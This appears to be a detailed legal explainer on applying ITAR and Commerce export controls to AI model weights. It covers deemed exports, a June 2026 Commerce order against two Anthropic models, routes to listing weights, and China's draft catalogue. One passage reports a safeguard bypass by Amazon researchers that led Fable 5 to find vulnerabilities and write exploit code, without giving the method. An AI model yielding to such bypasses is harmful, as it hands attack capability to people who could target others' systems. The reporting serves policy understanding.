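# What ITAR-Style Technical Data Controls Would Change Inside an AI Lab

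## What ITAR controls, and how showing data to someone can count as exporting it

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are the United States government's rules on exporting weapons, the information needed to make or use them, and help with either. They can apply to a conversation inside an American office as well as to goods shipped abroad. They do not list by name the models of frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Describing such a lab under ITAR therefore means assuming the State Department extends the rules, which it had not done by December 2026. The Commerce Department did bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that it acted under different rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

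Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Together with the code to run them, they make up the whole working model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold.

### From the statute to the Munitions List

Section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act lets the President control the export and import of "defense articles" and "defense services". Executive Order 13637 delegates the export side to the Secretary of State. The Secretary delegates the daily work to the official who supervises the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), the office that issues licences. ITAR is the set of regulations that the State Department has written under this authority, in parts 120 to 130 of title 22 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 120, which Lexaris' *22 CFR Part 120*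 reproduces, contains the purposes and definitions.

Part 121 is the United States Munitions List (USML). The State Department decides what goes on it, with the Defense Department's agreement. The table of contents in Squire Patton Boggs' *ITAR Practitioner's Handbook* (2023) lists 21 categories, including firearms, aircraft, military electronics, spacecraft and a final category for items not named elsewhere. A buyer's intentions, peaceful or military, do not by themselves determine whether an item is on the list.

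ITAR controls defense articles, technical data and defense services. A defense article is any item or technical data on the list, including unfinished castings once they are recognisable as parts of a weapon. (The definition also mentions "models", but next to "mockups", and plainly means physical ones.) Technical data is roughly the know-how behind a defense article, so the first two categories overlap. A defense service is assisting or training a foreign person, in the United States or abroad, in work such as designing, testing, repairing or using a defense article. Such assistance can qualify even if no controlled document changes hands. Giving a foreign person technical data is also a defense service, as is military training of foreign forces.

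AI made for weapons can already fall under these headings. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* raises the recurring question of whether the AI model is itself a defense article, and then how to treat its source code, architecture and training data.

Anyone who wants to export a defense article or furnish a defense service must first get DDTC's approval, unless an exemption applies. A business that makes even one defense article in the United States must also register with DDTC, whether or not it exports. A lab whose models went on the list would probably have to register even if all its customers and staff were American.

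### What counts as technical data

The current definition is in section 120.33, and eCFR's *Technical data* gives the text as it stood in August 2026. It has four limbs:

- Information that someone needs in order to design, develop, make, assemble, operate, repair, test, maintain or modify a defense article. The legal word is "required". Blueprints and photographs are among the examples, but so are instructions and documentation, so a test procedure can qualify as readily as a drawing.
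- Classified information about defense articles and services on the Munitions List, or about "600-series" items. These last are mostly military goods that State has moved off its own list and on to Commerce's.
- Information under an invention secrecy order, by which the government stops an inventor from disclosing what is in a patent application. The wording here does not mention defense articles at all.
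- Software directly related to a defense article. ITAR's idea of software is wide: it takes in algorithms, logic flow and the functional design of a system as well as finished programs.

Except for secrecy orders and the 600 series, information becomes technical data because of its relation to something already on the list. The recipe for training a commercial chatbot, however valuable or dangerous, is not technical data today under the first or fourth limb because the chatbot is not a defense article. If the State Department added the chatbot to the list, the lab's existing notes on how to train, run, test and modify it could become technical data the same day, so even a short entry could cover a very large number of documents.

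Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that ITAR defines technical data by what the information is for, not by who produced it, so a missile schematic from an AI model has the same status as one from a human engineer. DDTC had issued no authoritative guidance on this point when the article appeared.

The definition excludes four kinds of information: general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities; information in the public domain, a phrase to which ITAR gives a special and rather narrow meaning; telemetry data as defined in a note to the spacecraft category; and basic marketing information and general descriptions of a system. For an AI lab, the exclusion for taught principles would cover a good deal, such as the mathematics of gradient descent (the standard method for adjusting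 weights during training). It would be much less help with a training technique known only inside two companies, because that technique isn't commonly taught.

The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) reorganised the definitions, so older sources use different section numbers, as does some university guidance that hasn't been updated.

### Who is a foreign person

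Some non-citizens are US persons, not foreign persons. The definition of a US person in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) includes lawful permanent residents (green-card holders) and any "protected individual" under a provision of immigration law. That provision covers refugees, people granted asylum in the United States, and citizens, whom the definition does not mention by name. US persons also include companies and other bodies incorporated to do business in the United States, and federal, state and local government bodies.

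Everyone else is a foreign person. For individuals, this mostly means people in the country on temporary visas, and University of Washington's *Foreign Person* expressly includes those on study and work visas. A Canadian on a work visa is therefore a foreign person, even though a Chinese citizen with a green card is a US person. Foreign companies, foreign governments and their agencies, and international organisations also count as foreign persons.

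ITAR appears to treat a refugee without a green card as a US person, though its definition of a foreign person is clumsily drafted. The text in eCFR's *Foreign person* covers anyone who is not a permanent resident "or" not a protected individual, which, taken literally, would include that refugee. But the companion definition of a US person requires only one of the two statuses. Boston College's *Key Definitions* follows that reading and lists green-card holders, refugees and asylees as US persons.

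### Export without shipment

Under ITAR, sending a defense article out of the country is an export. The definition also includes handing an article to a foreign embassy in Washington or performing a defense service for a foreign person. Inside a lab, the most important kind of export is releasing technical data to a foreign person within the United States. This is called a deemed export because the law treats it as an export even though nothing crosses a border.

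Under ITAR, technical data is "released" when a foreign person learns it by inspecting a defense article or through a spoken or written exchange. Inspection counts only if it reveals technical data, so a glimpse of a closed casing would not normally be enough. A release also occurs when someone uses "access information" (such as a decryption key, network code, or password) to let a foreign person see or possess the data unencrypted, or to decrypt it outside the United States. A company needs authorization before it gives a foreign person a password that would open such data.

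Suppose a company in Ohio makes turbine blades for a fighter's engine, and the blade is on the Munitions List. At a meeting, an American engineer puts a drawing of the blade's cooling channels on the screen and explains the spacing of the holes. An Indian citizen on a work visa is in the room. The drawing is technical data because it is information required to manufacture a defense article. The visa holder is a foreign person, so showing him the drawing and explaining it is a release. Because the release happened in the United States, it is a deemed export to India and to any other country where he has held citizenship or has permanent residency.

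The company therefore needed a licence before the meeting, unless an exemption applied. eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* requires one for oral, visual and documentary disclosures, whether in person, by telephone or electronically. A licence for this engineer would not let him explain the holes to a French colleague, because disclosure to a national of another country needs DDTC's written approval.

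If the man from India held a green card, there would be no export, because eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* excludes transfers of technical data to a US person in the United States from another person in the country. If the American had only explained why hot metal slowly deforms under load, as engineering courses do, the explanation would not have counted as technical data.

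### Classified information and trade secrets

The drawing in that example can be export-controlled without being classified. Classification is a separate government decision under Executive Order 13526, and it limits access to people who have a clearance and need the information. Export control depends on whether the recipient is a US person or a foreign person. An American machinist with no clearance may study unclassified technical data without his employer needing an export licence, but he may not see a classified drawing.

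Trade secrecy protects commercially valuable information that an owner takes care to keep confidential, and the owner decides whom to tell. Export control doesn't leave that choice to the owner, who can commit a violation by willingly sharing a drawing with a foreign colleague.

One document can fall under all of these at once, because ITAR applies in addition to other laws, as Lexaris shows in section 120.7. An exporter of classified technical data needs DDTC's approval and must also follow the Defense Department's manual on industrial security. Theft of trade secrets has its own criminal statute, but a conviction for theft involving a defense article also generally makes a person ineligible to take part in ITAR business. A lab's unreleased weights are ordinarily just trade secrets, and trade-secret law lets the lab show them to any employee it trusts. If ITAR covered the weights, the lab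 could no longer freely show them to employees who are foreign persons.

### ITAR beside the Commerce rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the EAR, a set of export rules that mainly cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Their licensing works on a different principle from ITAR's.

| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | State Department (DDTC) | Commerce Department (BIS) |
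| Subject matter | Defense articles, technical data and defense services on the Munitions List | Items on the Commerce Control List, other items under Commerce's jurisdiction, and some activities of US persons |
| Usual licence rule | Approval before any export, unless an exemption applies | Depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use; some exports need no licence |

ITAR requires exporters to get permission by default, though its exemptions can be substantial. DLA Piper's *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption* (2026) describes the December 2025 rule that finalized an exemption for defense trade with Australia and the United Kingdom. Under the EAR, the default varies. Just Security gives the example of a transfer that may need no licence for a Canadian in Canada and may be forbidden outright for a Russian in Russia. BIS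 can also impose a new licence requirement on a single company's specified exports by sending it an "is-informed" letter, as it did in June 2026.

Both ITAR and the EAR have deemed exports. According to Harvard Law Review, the EAR's rule covers technology and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form that a computer runs. ITAR's definitions of software and technical data don't make this distinction. This could matter for weights, which look more like something a computer runs than something a person reads.

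### The state of the lists in December 2026

State amends the Munitions List often, but none of its recent amendments addresses general-purpose AI models. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) made targeted revisions in August 2025, which removed lead-free birdshot and some satellite-navigation equipment and added advanced aircraft parts and large uncrewed underwater vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *Department of State Issues Final Rule, Effective Sept. 15, 2025, Updating ITAR*. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* amendment of August 2026 deals with civil aircraft that carry survivability equipment. Two more rules came on September 18, 2026. CM Trade Law reports that one narrows the controls on certain underwater vehicles and the other clarifies when State's policy is to refuse a licence.

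The entry that comes closest to AI is Category XI(b), under military electronics. A temporary wording of this entry expressly includes software, and the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) extended that wording until August 30, 2028. The software must be specially designed for intelligence purposes and must collect, exploit or analyse signals in the electromagnetic spectrum, or counter such activity. A model a contractor built to sift intercepted radio traffic might well meet that test. A general-purpose assistant would not meet it merely because an intelligence agency found it useful, since the entry depends on what the software was designed for.

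The Commerce Department planned to add AI model weights to its own export control list as part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and completed the rescission in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the document that completed it, states that BIS had never enforced the rule.

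## The June 2026 order barring foreign persons from two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's AI models by letter rather than through its control list, which had no working entry for model weights. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could have the models, and within hours Anthropic had switched them off for all customers worldwide. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the restriction the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic had received no warning and had made no preparations for it.

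### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters diverted many cybersecurity requests to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws. Freifeld of Reuters cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

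The is-informed letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, it covered sending either model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person within the United States. The requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

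Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex. The annex named more than 100 organisations, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

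| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | General public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| July 1 | General public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

### Whom the letter covered

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order about "foreign nationals", and many news reports repeated the phrase, but the letter itself used the term "foreign person". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's operative sentence, which required a licence for export to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

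The difference between "foreign national" and "foreign person" would have mattered to a Chinese citizen with a green card. She is a foreign national in ordinary speech, but she is not a foreign person under the EAR's definition, as Harvard Law Review describes it, or under ITAR's. The June 26 letter used the looser phrase "foreign national employees", but only to release people from a requirement that had never applied to green-card holders.

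The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic did so because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. An IP address gives only a user's rough location, which didn't help because the letter also covered foreign persons inside the United States.

Even checking every account holder's passport would not have identified every foreign user. Greenberg Traurig points out that businesses build models into their internal tools, coding environments and automated agents. A request to Anthropic may therefore come from a customer's software, triggered by an employee whose citizenship only the customer knows. HSF Kramer, a law firm, reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data, presumably because of the order.

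The order also covered Anthropic's own employees, many of whom were foreign nationals, according to *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026). From June 12, employees who were foreign persons could not use either model without a licence, even in the company's American offices. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) warned that a control reaching such staff might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic was training a new safeguard during those weeks. Its public posts don't give the number of employees affected or say whether their absence slowed the work.

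The June 26 letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. For the next four days, a French engineer at the company could, on paper, use Mythos 5 but still needed a licence for the other version, which was the same underlying model with more safeguards. The remaining restriction therefore made little sense as a way to keep the underlying model from her.

### The Amazon report and Anthropic's reply

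The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards were supposed to block. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The administration's account comes largely from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as summarised by Rozenshtein. Sacks described the bypass as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic had refused, and officials had then reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort. Semafor reports another worry, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China.

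The letter instead cited an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users would get the models, and Freifeld names China and Russia among the countries of concern. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* observes that the letter did not mention cybersecurity.

Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and had exposed nothing unusual. It ran the same tasks on other models and reported on June 30 that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw.

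If those results are right, a Chinese model could already give a Chinese intelligence service anything in the Amazon report that the order withheld. But the comparison was Anthropic's own and covers only the behaviour in that report. A wider bypass of Fable 5 might have opened up the full abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company said that no tester had found such a "universal" bypass, but that someone probably would eventually. So the two sides disagreed partly about how much a small failure of the safeguards reveals about the chance of a large one, and testing other models on the same small tasks can't settle that.

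More than 80 security professionals signed an open letter asking Commerce to lift the restrictions. Luta Security, a company involved in the letter, compared the order to the international controls on "intrusion software" agreed in 2013, whose broad wording unintentionally covered people who report and fix vulnerabilities.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. It is unclear how much each of these influenced the decision to lift the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the original letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he credited such assessments to another Commerce body,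 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June 12 letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
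- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence uses or users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither fits the letter well. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to Canadians and Russians. BIS more often uses is-informed letters for dealings with particular customers, such as sales of semiconductor equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown calls the letter's worldwide reach unprecedented but thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding a risk.

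In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter didn't need one. That may be true of such letters in general, but section 4817's requirement may still apply.

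A more basic difficulty is that export rules apply to exports, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website when the order came. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

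Commerce's best answer may be distillation, which means training one model on another's replies to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign labs do this, so access can leak some of what makes a model valuable. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because the EAR excludes object code from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code.

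Rozenshtein raises a different theory, that some of a model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information necessary for, for example, building cyberattack tools. This theory avoids the problem of release, since the user receives the answer. But the letter imposed its requirement on the two models by name and did not specify any outputs.

The order had a much stronger legal basis for employees who could access the weights. They receive the technology itself, and both Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review treat weights as the part of a model most likely to count as technology. An employee who only chats with the model through a company interface is in much the same legal position as a customer, so the order could be doubtful for that employee even if it is well founded for a colleague with access to the weights.

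Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API lets other software use a model.) If the letter didn't restrict that access, Anthropic could lawfully have left its customers connected. But Anthropic had 90 minutes to decide and faced a threat of criminal penalties in the letter, so it had little reason to test that reading.

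### The lawsuit and the bill

Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, filed its complaint in the federal district court in Washington on June 23, asking the judge to vacate the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the President's emergency sanctions powers.

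Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the government can argue that the case is moot. No ruling had become public by early December 2026, so it remains unsettled whether remote access to a model is an export.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS express authority over remote access to items that fall under the EAR. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. Mayer Brown still described it as pending at the end of June, and it does not appear to have become law since.

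The firm reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority today. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) is more cautious, stating only that existing law "does not explicitly address" remote access, so Commerce could still argue that it already has the power. The bill also might not cover a chatbot. The Senate version deals with access through cloud infrastructure, and IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the bill's definition is too narrow even for rented chips.

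Without waiting for the Senate, BIS issued an interim final rule on November 16, 2026 that restricts China's remote access to advanced computing, according to *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026). The rule covers the hardware that runs models and does not settle whether a conversation with a model such as Fable 5 is an export.

### The threat to other labs

The June order applied to one company, but administration officials had reportedly floated barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models altogether, according to reporting by The Information cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Industry objections kept the idea out of a June 2 executive order, which instead set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. These second-hand accounts of private discussions don't show how close the idea came to adoption.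 The Just Security article proposes vetting staff according to how sensitive their access is.

No comparable order against another lab is publicly known, but the episode probably changed how other labs think about voluntary cooperation. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, at the administration's request, limited a preview of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners on June 26, the day of the second letter. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that labs now know BIS can restrict the spread of their models if they stay outside the voluntary scheme.

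### How far the case carries over to ITAR

Anthropic's practical trouble with nationality would also arise under ITAR, because ITAR has its own deemed-export rule. A lab with a model on the Munitions List would need to know the status of anyone who might receive controlled information from it. If it lacked those records when the listing took effect, shutting everyone out could again be the only safe option.

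The legal arguments are weaker under ITAR. ITAR doesn't draw the EAR's line between source code and object code, and the BIS opinions on cloud software interpret Commerce's rules, not the State Department's. A customer could still argue that chatting with a model reveals no technical data about how it works. Separately, ITAR can cover an answer that contains weapons know-how, even if the model itself isn't on any list.

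Permission for foreign staff would also be harder to get under ITAR. Lutnick exempted all of Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 requirement, whatever their nationality. Under ITAR, as Just Security notes, the State Department has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. The June exclusion lasted 18 days at most, so it offers no evidence of how excluding such employees for a long time would affect a lab's hiring or research.

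Commerce imposed its controls by letter in one evening and withdrew them with another letter. To add a model to ITAR or remove it, the State Department would ordinarily have to amend the Munitions List with the Defense Department's agreement. A lab might therefore get more warning than Anthropic did, but it would be unlikely to be free of the controls in 18 days.

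## How weights could be put on the Munitions List, and whether they should be

The State Department could bring model weights under ITAR without a new act of Congress. It could write a new Munitions List entry for weights, place one company's model in the list's catch-all category, or find that a model is directly related to a weapon already on the list. Some of these routes would give a lab very little warning.

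### The legal routes

To add an entry to the list, the State Department drafts a description, gets the Defense Department's agreement and publishes an amendment. Section 120.2, which Lexaris reproduces, allows changes to the list's scope only by amendment. State doesn't have to ask for public comment first, because section 120.20, in eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*, classes the administration of ITAR as a foreign affairs function, which is largely exempt from the usual rules on administrative procedure. Companies may still get advance notice. State published a batch of additions and removals in January 2025 that took effect that September.

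Category XXI covers articles, technical data and services that the list does not name elsewhere. Under a note in eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, a newly controlled item goes there until State amends the category where it belongs. DDTC decides case by case, looking at what the item does, how well it performs, and what controls other countries impose on such items. According to *New export data element adopted for certain items*, DDTC then notifies a company, usually the original manufacturer, that a specific product falls in the category, and issues a number for use in export filings.

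This would work much like Commerce's letter to Anthropic, with one agency notifying one company about one product. A lab might object that State had changed the list's scope without amending it, and State could answer that Category XXI is already part of the list. The lab would have trouble getting a court to decide, because section 38(h) of the Arms Export Control Act bars judicial review of designations made "in regulations". The lab could argue that this bar doesn't apply, since a notice to one company is not obviously a regulation, but section 120.20 also excludes review under the Administrative Procedure Act. The lab could still raise constitutional objections, as cryptographers did when encryption software was on the list.

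The "directly related" route is narrower. If a contractor trained a copy of a general model on a missile's test data so that it could plan the missile's flight path, the new weights could well be software directly related to the missile, and therefore technical data. The original model would not become technical data merely because someone had built on it, and it might not even if an army installed it unchanged in a listed command system. The list's categories include a paragraph (x), which lets an exporter put Commerce-controlled software "used in or with defense articles" on a State Department licence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) shows it in Category XX. That paragraph would be pointless if such use always made the software a defense article.

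State can also decide that an existing entry has covered something all along. It did this with Category XI(b), the entry for intelligence software, according to *Temporary export control change for military electronics extended*. State concluded that exporters might read the entry's 2014 wording to exclude some analytics software that, in State's view, had always been on the list, so it changed the wording.

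A lab unsure which agency controls its product can ask DDTC for a formal ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination, without registering first. DDTC gives a preliminary response within 10 working days. If the lab has no final answer after 45 days, it may ask for faster handling. It can appeal a ruling twice within the State Department. If DDTC ruled that Commerce has jurisdiction, the lab could rely on that ruling until State changed the list or issued a new one.

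### Whether a general-purpose model meets the test

Section 120.3 gives State two main grounds for treating an unlisted item as a defense article. The item may provide performance equivalent to something on the list, or "a critical military or intelligence advantage" that warrants control. Intended use alone doesn't settle the matter, so showing that nearly all of a lab's customers were civilians, or that one was an army, wouldn't be enough to decide whether control applies.

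The equivalence test doesn't fit general-purpose models well. If an AI office assistant could sort intercepted radio messages as well as the software in Category XI(b), a literal reading of section 120.3 might cover it, even though people use it mostly for spreadsheets. But State limited that entry to software designed for intelligence work, and using equivalence to cover other software would remove the limit.

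The "critical advantage" test is a better fit, at least for some models. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5's hacking ability is the kind of evidence the State Department would want. A model that drafts emails and summarises meetings would be a poor candidate for the list even if it were very large.

However, a capability that is unique in June may be available from a foreign competitor by December, and section 120.3 has no mechanism for dropping a model when that happens. Section 38(f) of the Arms Export Control Act requires the government to notify Congress at least 30 days before it removes an item from the list, but not before it adds one. A fixed description of today's best models could therefore stay in force long after those models become ordinary.

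### What each regime would mean for a lab

State could list weights under ITAR, Commerce could add an entry to its own control list, or Commerce could write to individual companies again, and these options differ greatly in practice.

| | Munitions List | Commerce list entry | Letter to one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone dealing in a model that fits the entry, or in one placed in Category XXI | Anyone exporting a model that fits the entry | The company that receives it |
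| Licence scope | Exports to all foreign destinations and foreign persons, unless an exemption applies | The destinations and recipients that Commerce chooses | Whatever the letter specifies |
| Foreign product containing the weights | The weights stay controlled, however small a part they are | Often free if controlled US content is a small share of the value | Commerce's rules on US content, subject to the letter |
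| Refusals | Policy of denial for China and some other countries, with wide discretion elsewhere | A review policy that Commerce can vary by country | BIS decides under the letter and its regulations |
| How it ends | Removal from the list, after notice to Congress | Amendment by Commerce | Another letter |

Under ITAR, the lab would have to file most licence applications itself, because foreign companies generally cannot obtain export licences. A French hospital that wanted the weights on its own servers, for example, would need the American lab to apply. For each exempt export, the exporter must still record the recipient's name and address, the stated use, the date and the method of transmission. For technical data, it must also certify in writing which exemption applies and keep the certificate for five years. This is manageable for an exporter making a dozen shipments of radar parts,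 but much harder for a lab that copies new checkpoints between data centres in several countries every day.

The rule on products that contain a controlled item could matter even more. Section 120.11(c) keeps a defense article under ITAR after someone builds it into an unlisted product. If a German carmaker put listed weights in a car's voice assistant, the weights would remain a defense article, and selling the car in Brazil could require the State Department's approval. Under Commerce's rules, a foreign product is usually exempt from American control if controlled US content makes up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few destinations. That exemption might cover the car but not a chatbot application whose value lies almost entirely in the model. If the carmaker only sent questions to a model on the lab's servers, the car would not contain the weights.

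State may also refuse an application, or suspend a licence without prior notice, whenever it considers this in the interest of national security or foreign policy or "otherwise advisable". A lab that had placed weights in a foreign data centre under licence might have to withdraw them at short notice. ITAR's exemptions generally don't apply to countries covered by its policy of denial.

### Entry 4E091, a control designed for weights

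The fullest American attempt at such a control is entry 4E091 on Commerce's list, part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the agency chose weights because the architecture and supporting code of AI models are often public, or easier to reconstruct than new weights are to train. Someone who obtains the weights therefore skips the most expensive part of the work.

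The entry covered closed models, meaning those whose developers have not published the weights, if training had used at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in training as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights) and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

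The control did not cover published weights or the weights of any closed model less capable than the best published one, even if the closed model's training had passed the threshold. The entry would have covered fewer closed models whenever someone released a stronger open model. A fixed munitions entry would become outdated as models improved. This approach solves much of that problem, although somebody would have to decide which of two models was more capable.

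BIS required a licence to export controlled weights to any destination. It planned to judge applications by the sensitivity of the destination, the performance of the model and the security measures the recipient accepted. An exception allowed transfers to certain companies based in the United States or 18 close partner countries. BIS wanted the best American weights stored abroad only under stringent security, but it recognised that labs might need foreign data centres to serve their customers well.

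The licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports, so a lab's foreign employees in the United States could have kept working with the weights without licences. Neither ITAR nor the June 2026 letter to Anthropic would ordinarily have allowed this. BIS accepted the risk that employees who could copy the weights might steal them, and concentrated on where the files went.

Companies were to begin complying on May 15, 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it with a new one in November 2026. So 4E091 can show how officials would draft a control on weights but not how well one would work. The new rule instead tightened controls on the chips used to train and run models. Its requirements include licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American-headquartered companies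 that meet reporting conditions.

### China's draft catalogue

China has proposed export controls on its own models with the same compute threshold. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The comment period ran until November 15.

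The journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives the thresholds for large models. Exports would need permission if a model met any one of these:

- at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training;
- at least two trillion parameters;
- capability among the top ten in the world.

Separate rules cover training data and ban outright the export of models trained on what China classes as "core" national data. Agents have their own thresholds, such as the ability to plan a chain of at least 20 subtasks with a specified accuracy.

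The parameter test would catch some models that the compute test misses. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the rule of thumb then counts only that fraction. A model with two trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would need about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a tenth of the compute threshold. The ranking test would catch an efficient model that fell below both thresholds. Unlike 4E091, it would always control some models, because there is always a top ten. However, Chinese officials say they will remove outdated technologies, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

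Like 4E091, the draft is lenient toward open models. It excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. According to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), developers who open their models in future could get automatic licences. 荣 lists Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 as exceeding two trillion parameters, but only ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, clearly falls outside the public-domain exclusion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, but its weights are already public.

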